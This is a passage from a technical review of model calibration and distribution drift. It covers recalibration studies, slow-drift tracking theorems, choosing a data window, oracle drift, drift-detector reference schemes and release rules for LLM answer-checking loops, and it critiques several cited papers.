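A few recent labels can replace the estimate of π. Sun and colleagues propose calibrating the model on plentiful old data and using recent labels only to adjust for the new class frequencies. According to their theory, reducing the permitted error a hundredfold requires about 100 times as many recent labels with this approach and 1,000 times as many when recalibrating from scratch by binning. The saving depends on the label-shift assumption, because the recent labels are too few to estimate the new fraud rate at each score.

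### When fresh labels mislead

Recalibrating on fresh labels can also do harm if conditions change again before the operator uses the new map. Liu used 40.4 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014 to measure how often recalibration does harm to models that predict whether a user will click on an ad.

Liu trained a logistic regression and two neural networks on five days of data and tested them on the next four days, then moved the training window forward by one day and repeated this. For each test day, Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the six hours just before the test period. Three models, two methods and eight test days made 48 recalibrations, which Liu repeated with three random seeds. To compute the calibration error, Liu sorted the scores into 15 bins and averaged the gaps between each bin's mean score and click rate, weighted by bin size.

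No model's calibration error grew steadily with time since training. For the logistic regression, whose results barely varied between seeds, the errors on the four successive test days averaged 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 with the first training window. With the second, they averaged 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107. On both days that Liu tested in full with both windows, the logistic regression trained on more recent data was less well calibrated.

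At best, recalibration cut calibration error by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. But it increased the error in 14 to 17 of the 48 cases, depending on the seed. In the worst case, the error rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112. Scores had been 0.0071 too low on average in the six hours before that day, so Platt scaling raised them, but on the day itself they were already 0.0031 too high on average.

A shortage of labels can't explain this, because the standard error of the click rate over six hours was below 0.0005. The length of the fitting period mattered more. The table covers the 36 recalibrations for which Liu could vary that length without changing the test data.

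| Hours used for fitting | Recalibrations that increased the error, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 9–11 |

Liu then drew small samples from the 12-hour periods, each with as many impressions as a single hour. These samples had about 5% of the 12-hour data but gave 88% of the improvement that the full 12 hours gave over fitting on one hour. An operator who can get only a few labels should therefore spread them over a longer period instead of taking the latest ones. Fitting on a full day did worse than fitting on 12 hours, possibly because some hours of the day resemble the next day more than others do, but Liu couldn't separate the effect of the hour of day from the effect of the data's age.

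Liu also tried to prevent harm with a simple gate that allowed isotonic regression only if the model's calibration error in the preceding six hours exceeded 0.0061. Liu chose this limit using the first training window. With the second window, the average calibration error was 0.0082 with the gate, 0.0081 when Liu always used isotonic regression and 0.0083 without recalibration. Always using Platt scaling gave 0.0075, although it had been the weaker method with the first window. The gate failed because error in the preceding hours predicted the next day's error poorly (the correlation was about 0.39). Liu didn't test a gate based on W1.

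The two training windows share four of their five days, and the test periods share three of their four, so the results can't separate the effect of time since training from that of the date, the weekday or the particular days used for training. They also can't establish that 12 hours is the best length in general. Independent replications would require a longer record, because a training window and its test period take up nine of the ten days of data. The results do refute one argument for recalibrating on a fixed schedule, which is that miscalibration always grows with a model's age.

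The stakes in this study were small. In a simulated ad auction, recalibration changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%.

### Combining drift with a measure of reliability

Rahman and Tabassum's policy for loans, Drift-Triggered Reliability Control, does nothing when drift is low. It recalibrates under moderate drift only if calibration error is also high, but retrains under severe drift even if calibration error and AUC are both still good. The paper describes the policy as intervening only when drift coincides with lower reliability, which is true for moderate drift but not for severe drift.

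The researchers compared the policy with an unchanged model, annual recalibration and annual retraining. The table gives averages over the nine years. "Yearly change" is the sum of the average absolute changes in AUC and calibration error, so lower values mean steadier performance.

| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Yearly change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
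| Annual recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Annual retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved most of the improvement in ranking with a single retraining. It did little for calibration, which annual recalibration improved more while needing fewer resources. A similar policy with one recalibration instead of two had a lower calibration error (0.026 versus 0.032). Rahman and Tabassum preferred the policy with two because its performance was steadier, but steady performance does not ensure good calibration.

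The advantage in steadiness is also uncertain. The 95% intervals for yearly change overlap almost entirely, running from 0.026 to 0.069 for the triggered policy and from 0.028 to 0.066 for annual retraining. They were also computed by resampling whole years, which scrambles the order of the years, and yearly change depends on that order. The costs don't add up, since one retraining at 5 units and two recalibrations at 1 unit each total 7, not 12. The missing 5 units may be the initial training.

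The policy needs outcomes for every year's loans, and the study assumes that all defaults are known by the end of that year. A lender with this information could act on calibration error and AUC directly. Rahman and Tabassum don't report a policy that does this without a drift signal, so their results don't show how much the drift signal contributes.

### Buying labels before choosing an action

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, propose a system called Drift2Act that asks for a few outcomes before it acts. It works in four steps:

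1. Compare recent unlabelled cases with reference cases, using MMD and other signals, and estimate the probabilities of covariate shift, concept drift, drift in a subgroup and no drift.
2. Request labels for a random sample from a window of 1,024 recent cases.
3. Compute an upper limit on the model's error rate over the whole window.
4. If the limit is at most 20%, choose a cheap action such as recalibration. If it is higher, pass cases to a human and schedule a return to an earlier model or a retraining.

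With n labels, of which a share e reveal errors, the upper limit is

$$U = e + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}}$$

where δ is the permitted probability that the limit is too low. The n² allows the operator to look at the labels as they arrive and decide when to stop. The guarantee requires random sampling and covers only the window, so it doesn't limit the error on future cases.

The researchers tested Drift2Act on three streams of images, including tissue scans from several hospitals. Labels arrived after 50 steps, and the system could request at most 3,000. On the tissue scans, they report no steps with an error rate above 20%, compared with 7 for the same controller without the upper limit, 9 for scheduled retraining and 46 for a system that only raised alarms. Cutting the budget to 1,000 labels led to 2 such steps and lengthened recovery from 62 to 86 steps.

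These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's own definitions. Recovery time is defined as the number of steps until the error rate falls back below 20%. The alarm-only system took 210 steps to recover, so it should have had at least 210 violations instead of 46. Continual adaptation costs one unit per step, but the reported total is 58 units.

The stated sample sizes also seem too small. Drift2Act divides δ = 0.05 among the time steps, so it needs about 180 error-free labels to bring U below 20% at the first step, and more at later steps. It requests only 8 to 64 labels at a time, and with 64, U can't fall below about 31%. Unless it pools labels from several steps, it would pass every case to a human.

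Drift2Act recalibrates with temperature scaling, which never changes which class has the highest probability and so can't by itself reduce the error rate that U measures. Drift2Act nevertheless credits recalibration with reducing the error rate by up to 3.5 percentage points under drift, and attributes such gains to indirect benefits.

### Triggers, schedules and standing margins

An operator can also prepare for drift. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose W1 from the reference distribution is at most ρ. Under the conditions of the earlier bound, the expected loss can't rise by more than Lρ anywhere in the ball. The operator can keep Lρ as a safety margin, or choose scores that limit the worst expected loss in the ball.

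In the two-group example, the distance between A and B is 1, so a ball of radius 0.5 around the equal mix contains every possible mix. For the original score of 0.3, the margin is the 0.08 calculated earlier. If the model must give everyone the same score, 0.5 minimises the worst case. The table compares this standing precaution with recalibration after a trigger and excludes the estimation error from 200 labels.

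| Strategy | Loss before group A disappears | Loss until enough labels arrive | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.3, recalibrate when triggered | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Score 0.5 throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The precaution raises loss by 0.04 while nothing has changed and lowers it by 0.04 while the operator waits for labels. The trigger is therefore better on average if the period without change lasts longer than the wait. The precaution makes more sense when labels take a very long time to arrive or when even a short period of high loss is unacceptable.

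A smaller ball adds less loss before drift but protects against less drift. With a radius of 0.1, the best constant score is 0.34, which raises the loss before any drift from 0.210 to only 0.212. If group A then disappears, the loss rises to 0.276 and the operator still has to recalibrate.

A Wasserstein ball of joint distributions of scores and outcomes covers concept drift, unlike a ball of input distributions, but it may have to be very large. For example, when the fraud rates of large and small payments swap, the distance is 0.64. With L = 2, the margin would be 1.28, which is more than the maximum possible squared error of 1.

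A fixed schedule is useful because it doesn't depend on W1. After group A disappears, a monthly recalibration will correct the score once labels from group B arrive, even if the service doesn't record the group. Recalibrating when nothing has changed can add little to the expected loss. With 200 labels and a true rate of 0.3, it adds about 0.001, compared with 0.04 for a missed change in this example. The larger drawbacks are having to collect the labels and the risk, as in Liu's study, that they come from an unrepresentative period.

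The service can combine the two by labelling a small random sample every month and a larger one after an alarm. It would then recalibrate only if the gap between scores and outcomes was clearly larger than its standard error. With 200 labels and a score of 0.3, a gap of 0.20 is about six standard errors and justifies a correction, while a gap of 0.02 is less than one.

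## What do convergence guarantees under slow drift prove?

If the distribution of cases changes by only a limited amount at each step, a model that keeps updating stays close to the best model for the current distribution. The theorems prove only that its error settles at a level that depends on the drift rate. When the updates use noisy samples, this level is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so the drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

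### The drift-rate assumption

The usual assumption is that W1 between the distributions of consecutive steps never exceeds a drift rate D:

$$W_1(P_{t+1},P_t) \le D \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Here P_t is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at step t, so the assumption covers covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. By the triangle inequality, distributions k steps apart differ by at most kD. If each step is a day and D = 0.001, W1 is at most 0.05 after 50 days and 0.365 after a year.

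The slow-drift assumption limits how fast the data distribution changes but not how far it eventually moves. Shames and Farokhi (2020), in *Online Stochastic Convex Optimization*, give this as the reason for updating a model instead of preparing it for the worst case. A Wasserstein ball that contains every future distribution may be too large to be useful, or may not exist.

### The basic tracking result

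Let θ be the model's parameters, F_t(θ) the expected loss at step t, and θ*_t the parameters that minimise it. The proof uses three constants:

- μ is the curvature of the expected loss. The loss is strongly convex, which means that its gradient changes by at least μ per unit of distance between parameters.
- M is the most that this gradient can change per unit of distance between parameters.
- b is the most that the gradient of the loss on a single case can change per unit of distance between cases.

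The first step is to bound how far the best parameters can move. The gradient of F_t is zero at θ*_t. When the distribution changes, the average gradient at that point changes by at most bD, for the same reason that expected loss changes by at most L times W1. If θ*_t is a distance v from the new minimum, strong convexity implies that the new gradient there has size at least μv. So μv is at most bD, and the best parameters move by at most bD/μ.

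Shames and Farokhi's version of this limit is larger by a factor equal to the number of parameters, because they assume a Lipschitz constant for each component of the gradient and sum over the components. Combining them with the Euclidean norm would reduce the factor to the square root of the number of parameters, for example from 100 to 10 with 100 parameters.

Next, suppose the operator updates the model with an exact gradient step of size η, θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇F_t(θ_t). If η is at most 2/(μ + M), the step multiplies the distance to θ*_t by at most 1 − ημ. Larger steps can overshoot in directions where the loss is steep. Writing e_t for the distance between θ_t and θ*_t, and allowing for the movement of the best parameters, gives

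$$e_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\mu)\,e_t + \frac{bD}{\mu}$$

The first term shrinks the error by at least ημe_t and the second adds at most bD/μ. These balance when the error is

$$e = \frac{bD}{\eta\mu^2}$$

so the error settles at or below this value, the steady-state error.

For example, suppose the fraud model gives every request the same score θ, and its loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − Y)². The gradient is θ − Y, so b, μ and M all equal 1, and the best score is the current fraud rate. If η = 0.1, each update moves the score a tenth of the way to that rate. If D = 0.001, the steady-state error is at most 0.01. When the fraud rate rises by 0.001 every day, the score ends up exactly 0.01 too low, because a tenth of that gap equals the day's rise. No smaller limit would therefore hold for this loss.

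Convergence here means that the parameters get close to the best ones and stay close. In the example, a starting error of 1 falls to about 0.015 after 50 steps and 0.010 after 100, but further updates don't reduce it as long as the fraud rate keeps rising.

Shames and Farokhi also distinguish between acting before the current step's update and acting after it. In the example, waiting for the update reduces the error only from 0.010 to 0.009, and a service that must score a payment immediately can't wait for its outcome.

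### Sampling noise and the best step size

With exact gradients, large steps are best. A step of η = 1 would set the score to the current fraud rate and leave a lag of only 0.001. But the service has to estimate the gradient from a sample, and a large step also copies the sample's noise into the model.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, separate these effects. If σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate and v limits how far the best parameters move per step, then, apart from a constant factor, the average squared error is at most

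$$(1-\eta\mu)^t e_0^2 + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\mu} + \left(\frac{v}{\eta\mu}\right)^2$$

The first term is what remains of the starting error, the second comes from noise, and the third comes from lag. Cutler and colleagues measure drift by how far the best parameters move, not by W1, but the limit v = bD/μ converts a drift rate in W1 into their measure.

In the fraud example, suppose the service gets 16 labels a day and the fraud rate is near 20%, so each day's estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The table gives the long-run errors when the fraud rate rises by 0.001 a day, treating the noise as constant.

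| Step size | Error from noise | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 0.07 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.058 |

The best step size is about 0.07. Minimising the sum of the noise and lag terms in Cutler and colleagues' formula gives η = (2v²/(μσ²))^(1/3), which is 0.06 here. With this choice, the error grows as the cube root of the drift rate v. If drift is fast compared with the noise, this expression for η no longer applies and the largest permitted step, 1/(2M), is best.

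Shames and Farokhi's bound doesn't include this trade-off. Its noise term is the same for every small step size, because the proof allows for gradient errors that all point in the same direction. Cutler and colleagues assume the errors average to zero, so small steps cancel much of the noise.

Small steps remove a large starting error slowly, so Cutler and colleagues start with large steps and reduce them in stages, each time choosing the midpoint between the current step size and the best long-run one. With a starting error of 0.5 in the fraud example, their formulas give about 17 steps for this schedule and 64 for a constant step size, ignoring constant factors.

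A deployed service runs only once, so an average over many possible runs is of limited use. Cutler and colleagues also prove that, if extreme noise and extreme movements are rare enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error at the end of the schedule is at most a constant times log(1/δ) times its best long-run level. For δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is about 4.6.

### Losses that are not strongly convex

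Many models have several equally good sets of parameters, which strong convexity rules out. If a score depends only on the sum of two parameters, for instance, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Pun, Farokhi and Shames (2023), in *Distributionally Time-Varying Online Stochastic Optimization under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, replace strong convexity with a weaker requirement:

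$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F_t(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(F_t(\theta)-F_t^*\big)$$

where F*_t is the lowest possible expected loss at step t. The gradient must be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution. The loss need not be convex, and several sets of parameters can be equally good.

Because the best parameters may not be unique, the proof tracks the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible expected loss. An exact gradient step multiplies this gap by at most 1 − 2μζ, where ζ = η − η²M/2. Drift can then widen the gap by at most 2LD, since it can raise the model's expected loss by up to LD and reduce the lowest possible loss by up to LD. In the long run, the gap is therefore at most LD/(μζ), plus a term for sampling noise.

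Pun and colleagues' bound includes an unnecessary term for the change in gradients. The parameters that are best at the new step were also available at the old one, so the old minimum was no higher than the loss those parameters had at the old step. That loss differs from the new minimum by at most LD.

The weaker condition gives a looser bound. In the fraud example with η = 0.1 and exact gradients, L is 0.5 and the bound on the gap is 0.0053. The actual gap is half the square of the lag, or 0.00005, which is about a hundred times smaller than the bound.

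Pun and colleagues apply their result to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. For this measure, they establish the condition only for part of the parameter space, so the guarantee holds only if every update stays inside that part.

### Dynamic regret

Many papers express their results as dynamic regret, which is the sum over all steps of the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss at that step. Suppose the fraud rate rises steadily from 10% to 60% over 500 days and the model's score is always 0.01 too low. The gap is 0.00005 a day, so the dynamic regret is 0.025. Ordinary regret instead compares the model with the best fixed score, which here is 0.35. The gaps for that fixed score add up to about 5.2, so the model's ordinary regret is about −5.2. Ordinary regret can therefore be very low even for a model that follows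 the drift badly, as long as the best fixed score would have done worse.

Papers often aim for sublinear dynamic regret, meaning that the average gap per step tends to zero. This is impossible when the drift rate is constant. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proves this with a target that jumps at random between two values. No method can predict the next value, so the best guess is the midpoint. If the values are D apart and the loss is half the squared error, the average gap can't fall below D²/8, however long the method runs.

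For noisy gradients, Yang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. Over T steps, regret grows no faster than √(VT), where V is the total distance that the best parameters travel. If these move by v at every step, V is about vT, so the bound on average regret per step is proportional to √v and doesn't shrink as T grows.

Pun and colleagues obtain sublinear regret only if the average drift per step shrinks as T grows. With constant sampling noise and a step size proportional to 1/√T, the total W1 drift must grow more slowly than √T. They also allow it to grow in proportion to √T, but their regret bound is then proportional to T, so it is no longer sublinear. Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, measure drift by the change in average gradients and likewise need it to shrink as T grows.

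These results suit a system that is stabilizing after a change. If the system drifts indefinitely, the steady-state error is more informative than the growth rate of regret.

### How much history to use

An operator who refits the model from scratch faces a similar choice. Suppose one labelled case arrives at each step and the operator fits the model to the latest n cases. Sampling noise contributes an error of about 1/√n. The oldest case comes from a distribution up to nD away, so old data contribute at most about nD. The total is

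$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + nD$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives n = (2D)^(−2/3) and an error of 1.5 × (2D)^(1/3). For D = 0.001, the best window has about 63 cases and the error is about 0.19. A window of 10 cases gives 0.33 because of noise, and one of 250 gives 0.31 because of old data. If drift were a thousand times slower, the best window would have 6,300 cases, and the error would fall only tenfold, to 0.019.

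More labels per step shorten the best window. With m labels per step, the noise term becomes 1/√(mn), where n now counts steps. For 200 labels a day and D = 0.001, the best window is about 11 days and the error is 0.032.

Shames and Farokhi conclude instead that, in theory, it is best to use only the newest batch. Their bound favours this because it treats each batch's sampling error separately and ignores the reduction in error from averaging across batches. With one case per step, the newest batch would be a single case, whose error of about 1 is five times that of the 63-case window even under steady drift. They accept that a longer window may be better in practice.

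The noise term in these guarantees also depends on the number of features, because it uses the W1 distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from. But an update needs only the average gradient at the current parameters, and the error of that average falls as 1/√n for any number of features, where n is the sample size.

Research on this trade-off is older than the use of W1. Sachs and colleagues trace the study of learning from slowly changing distributions to a 1992 paper by Peter Bartlett. The main papers measure drift differently:

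- Bartlett used total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of cases.
- Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) used discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class under consideration.
- Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) also used a discrepancy over a class of models, and they choose the window without knowing the drift rate.

The choice of distance determines what counts as slow drift. In the earlier example where every score rises from 0.249 to 0.251, W1 is only 0.002, but total variation reaches its maximum of 1 because the old and new scores don't overlap. When no two cases are more than 1 apart, W1 can't exceed total variation, so drift that is slow in total variation is also slow in W1, though the example shows that the reverse isn't true. Discrepancy is at most L times W1 if L is a Lipschitz constant for the loss of every model in the class, and discrepancy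 can be zero even when W1 is large.

In practice, the operator doesn't know the drift rate. Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* that Mazzetto and Upfal's method refits models several times at every step, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. Baby, Han and colleagues instead keep a small set of models with different starting dates and estimate each one's current accuracy on held-out cases. For each estimate, they start with the latest round and keep doubling the period as long as accuracy over the longer and shorter periods differs by no more than chance would explain. Their theory doesn't require a convex loss, but it assumes that the distribution stays the same between most consecutive rounds, so it suits occasional changes better than constant slow drift.

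The cube-root pattern also appears without convexity. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift*, study a type of generative model that learns to turn random noise into data. They measure drift by W2, the square root of the least average squared distance mass must travel, which is never smaller than W1. Over T steps with total drift V, their method's dynamic regret is of order T^(1/3)V^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors and terms for fitting and approximation error. If the distribution drifts by D at each step, V = DT and the average regret per step is of order D^(2/3). This regret is a squared error, so the error itself is of order D^(1/3). They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

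### Oracle drift

A change in the distribution may make every model worse without changing which model is best. Suppose the fraud rate rises from 10% to 15% while the model gives every request a score of 0.10. If the loss is half the squared error, the expected loss rises from 0.045 to 0.065. L is 0.4 for this score and W1 between the old and new outcome distributions is 0.05, so the rise of 0.020 is exactly L times W1. But changing the score to 0.15 lowers the loss by only 0.00125. Recalibration can't reverse the rest of the rise, which occurs because outcomes have become harder to predict.

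*Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) defines oracle drift, which measures only the part of the loss that a better choice of model could remove. It is the difference in expected loss, under the current distribution, between the model that would be best for a weighted mix of past distributions and the model that is best for the current one. In the example, oracle drift is 0.00125 when all the weight is on the old distribution.

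Oracle drift can be zero while other measures are large. Brock and Nagler consider a linear relation between features and outcome that stays fixed while the random variation around it grows. The best model doesn't change, so old cases are as useful as new ones for finding it. But every model's expected loss rises, which increases the discrepancy between old and new data. An operator who relied on discrepancy would discard useful data. The same can happen when the features drift but the relation stays the same. W1 between the joint distributions also grows in both cases, so a W1 alarm could trigger refitting when the best model hasn't changed.

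When the best model does move, the oracle drift is proportional to the square of the movement, because a loss is nearly flat around its minimum. For linear regression with p parameters, Brock and Nagler compare two limits on the excess loss from using about s past cases. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, they are

$$\frac{p}{s}+\kappa^2 s^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{p}{s}+\kappa s$$

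where κ is the drift per step. The first uses oracle drift and the second discrepancy. With p = 1 and κ = 0.001, the first suggests a history of about 100 cases and an excess loss of about 0.01, while the second suggests about 32 cases and an excess loss of about 0.03. For small κ, the first therefore allows a longer history and promises a lower loss.

The quadratic result requires enough variation in the current features to determine every parameter. It also requires the effect of drift on the best parameters to grow at most linearly with time. Brock and Nagler take the weights on past cases as given and don't say how an operator should choose them.

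### Choosing between models with old and new tests

Drift also affects the choice between models. The service may choose between Platt scaling and isotonic regression by fitting each on past periods and testing it on the periods that follow. In this form of cross-validation, each pair of training and test periods is a fold. Usually every fold counts equally, so results from years ago can outweigh recent ones.

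Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, proves a bound on how much worse the chosen model can be than the best candidate. This bound has terms for drift, errors in fitting and noise in the tests. When all folds are weighted equally, the drift term rises to its maximum as the record grows, because most folds come from the distant past. Giving recent folds more weight reduces the drift term but increases the noise term. With K folds, putting all the weight on the latest one multiplies the noise term by √K.

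Baranovski compared three rules: weighting all folds equally, using only the latest fold, and halving a fold's weight every five periods. The results on two datasets were opposite.

The first covered US earnings from 1975 to 2025, with candidate models that each predicted wages from a single characteristic. Sex was the best predictor until 1982, and education from 1983 on. With 2,000 workers a year, the latest fold alone adapted soonest, while the halving rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest fold was too noisy, and its excess loss was three to four times that of the halving rule.

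The second covered US flight delays from 2010 to 2025. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months, and other characteristics were usually best for only a month or two. With at least 250 flights a month, equal weights did best and the latest fold did worst. The latest fold still lost when Baranovski tested the models on every flight of the month, so noise doesn't explain the result. A short-lived change was usually about to end by the time it appeared in the tests.

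The halving rule was never the worst of the three, but with 250 flights a month its excess loss was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate, which Baranovski could identify only afterwards.

The theorem explains the direction of these results but not their size. Its noise terms alone were about 200 times the excess loss that Baranovski observed. It also measures drift by total variation. Because it assumes that the limit on drift between two periods grows with the time between them, it gives no reason to prefer recent folds when old conditions keep returning.

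### Guarantees for the trigger loop

The tracking theorems concern models that update at every step, while the trigger loop leaves the model alone until an alarm. The drift-rate assumption still has consequences for it. Let τ be the trigger threshold and ε a limit on how far the measured W1 can fall below the true value. While no alarm sounds, the true distance from the reference distribution is at most τ + ε. After k steps it is also at most kD. The expected loss of the unchanged model therefore satisfies

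$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_k}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[g]\big| \le L\,\min(kD,\ \tau+\varepsilon)$$

where g is the model's loss on a single case and P₀ is the reference distribution. Pun and colleagues prove the one-step version of the limit LkD, and adding up k steps gives the rest.

For example, if τ = 0.05 and each sample has 2,000 uniform scores, ε is about 0.03 at 95% confidence for a single check. If L = 2, the expected loss has changed by at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.16 while the monitor raises no alarm. Larger samples could lower this limit only to 0.10, because the threshold alone contributes 2 × 0.05.

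With D = 0.001, the true distance can't exceed 0.05 in fewer than 50 steps. If an alarm sounds on day 20 and the drift has been no faster than assumed, the true distance is at most 0.02, so at least 0.03 of the measured value comes from sampling error. An operator who trusts the assumed drift rate can treat such an alarm as false, but one who doesn't should check for a sudden change.

An operator who knows the maximum drift rate could also do without the monitor. Replacing the reference and recalibrating every 50 steps would keep the true distance at or below 0.05, with no need to allow for estimation error. Triggering recalibration from the monitor is useful when the operator isn't sure of the maximum rate, or when drift is usually much slower than that and a fixed schedule would recalibrate needlessly.

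When a deployment window covers several steps, its data lag behind the latest distribution. The mixture of distributions in a window of w steps can differ from the latest one by up to (w − 1)D/2. For a ten-day window and D = 0.001, this adds 0.0045 to the possible distance, or 0.009 to the limit on expected loss when L = 2.

The accuracy of recalibration limits how low the threshold can usefully be. In the example with one score for all requests, 200 labels a day and a drift rate of 0.001, the estimated fraud rate can be off by up to about 0.03 even with the best window. With a much lower threshold, recalibrating could add as much error as it removes.

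## What do the slow-drift guarantees leave unproved?

The tracking theorems assume that the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes slowly, but they don't prove that it does, and an operator without recent outcome data can't check. The assumption is least reliable when the model's decisions change people's behaviour, when the outcomes of blocked cases are never observed, or when an attacker chooses the inputs. Even if drift is slow, a limit on average loss doesn't rule out severe harm in rare cases.

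### Drift rates that nobody can check

The drift rate D bounds W1 between joint distributions of inputs and labels, but a monitor without labels measures drift only in the inputs or scores. If the fraud rates of large and small payments swap overnight, as in the earlier example, the slow-drift assumption fails while every measured distance stays near the noise floor.

A better test can't solve this problem. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a limit on any rule that uses records to distinguish two situations. For alarms, this means the chance of catching harmful drift exceeds the false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the records with and without the drift. If the drift leaves that distribution unchanged, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate catches it 5% of the time.

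Labels make joint drift visible, but only slowly. With 200 labels a day and a fraud rate near 20%, the difference between two days' estimated rates has a standard error of 0.04. A drift of 0.001 a day therefore takes 80 days to reach two standard errors, and the resulting change of 0.08 could have come from 80 small steps or from one jump.

An operator can instead work backwards from an acceptable error. In the fraud example with a step size of 0.1, the steady-state error is at most 10D, so it stays within 0.03 if D is at most 0.003. The operator can then check whether labelled records from past years ever show faster drift. This makes the assumption explicit, although past drift doesn't limit future drift.

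### Creeping references

Slow drift is the easiest case for a model that updates at every step, but a detector can miss it entirely if it uses a rolling reference, which is always the previous window. In the earlier example, scores rise by 0.01 at a time. With a trigger threshold of 0.05, and ignoring sampling error, fifty such shifts move the scores by 0.5 without an alarm.

A fixed reference detects this drift at the sixth shift, when the distance reaches 0.06. A growing reference, which keeps all earlier windows, detects it at the tenth. But a fixed reference can miss other changes. If scores first rise to 0.04 above the reference level and later drop to 0.04 below it, the distance is 0.04 both times, although the scores have fallen by 0.08. A double reference uses both comparisons and raises an alarm if either exceeds the threshold.

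| Reference | Fifty rises of 0.01 | Fall from 0.04 above to 0.04 below | The same cycle in every window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Alarm from the sixth rise | No alarm | No alarm |
| Rolling | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Double | Alarm from the sixth rise | Alarm | No alarm |

The last column assumes that the fixed reference covers whole cycles. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) works out which changes escape each kind of reference when data are unlimited and any distance above zero counts as drift. Two adjacent sliding windows miss exactly the patterns that repeat with the length of the window. A fixed reference misses the same patterns if their average matches the reference. A growing reference misses only changes that ended before monitoring began. A combination of detectors misses only the changes that all of them miss, so in this idealised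 setting a growing reference and a sliding one together miss nothing. The result doesn't extend to creeping drift, which escapes because real monitors need a threshold above zero.

Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In streams of 1,000 cases with windows of 100, the sliding windows and a fixed reference of 100 cases both missed a repeating pattern. A fixed reference of 150 cases detected it in at least 90% of 500 runs. Missing a repeating pattern can also be useful. On pressure data from a water network, one-day windows picked out weekends, while one-week windows mainly picked out a leak.

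A double reference requires two tests per window, so it needs a slightly higher threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. It also works only if the operator checks the model against outcomes before replacing the fixed reference. An operator who installs a new reference after every alarm without this check would get eight alarms during the fifty rises and still end up with scores 0.5 away from the original ones.

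### Guarantees that weaken over time

Some guarantees hold at every step but weaken as the number of steps grows. Cho and Sun study programs in which a language model proposes an answer, a checker scores it, and the cycle repeats until the program releases an answer or gives up. On a task the program can't solve, a wrong answer may eventually get a high score by luck.

Their rule compares each score with the scores of earlier wrong answers that also scored well. It turns each comparison into a factor that is large when the new score is unusually high, and multiplies the factors from all steps. The program releases its answer when the product reaches 1/α. If the earlier wrong answers remain representative, each factor averages at most 1 on an unsolvable task, and the probability of ever releasing an answer to such a task is at most α.

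Suppose instead that the comparison results drift, so that at each step their distribution is up to ε away from the assumed one in total variation. If no factor exceeds M, the average factor can now be as high as 1 + Mε. Over T steps these excesses multiply, and the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{false release within } T \text{ steps}) \le \alpha\,(1+M\varepsilon)^T$$

With α = 0.05, M = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.06 after 10 steps and 0.36 after 100. From step 152 it exceeds 1, so the theorem no longer rules out a high probability, though the actual probability may be much lower. Cho and Sun illustrate the formula with M = 1. This understates the problem, because if no factor exceeds 1, the product can't reach 1/α and the program would never release anything.

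An operator can compensate by starting with a smaller α. To keep the bound at 0.05 over 100 steps, α has to be 0.0069, so the product must reach 145 instead of 20 before the program releases an answer. This also delays correct answers. Because ε measures total variation, a small drift in W1 doesn't ensure that ε is small.

The steady-state error in the tracking theorems avoids this growth only while new labels arrive. In the fraud example with D = 0.001, the score lags by up to 0.01. If labels stop for 100 days, the lag can grow to 0.11.

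### Drift that the model causes

The drift considered so far comes from outside the model, but a model's predictions can also cause drift. For example, a lender that gives an applicant a high risk score may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

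Let P_θ be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues assume that similar models lead to similar distributions:

$$W_1(P_\theta, P_{\theta'}) \le S\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

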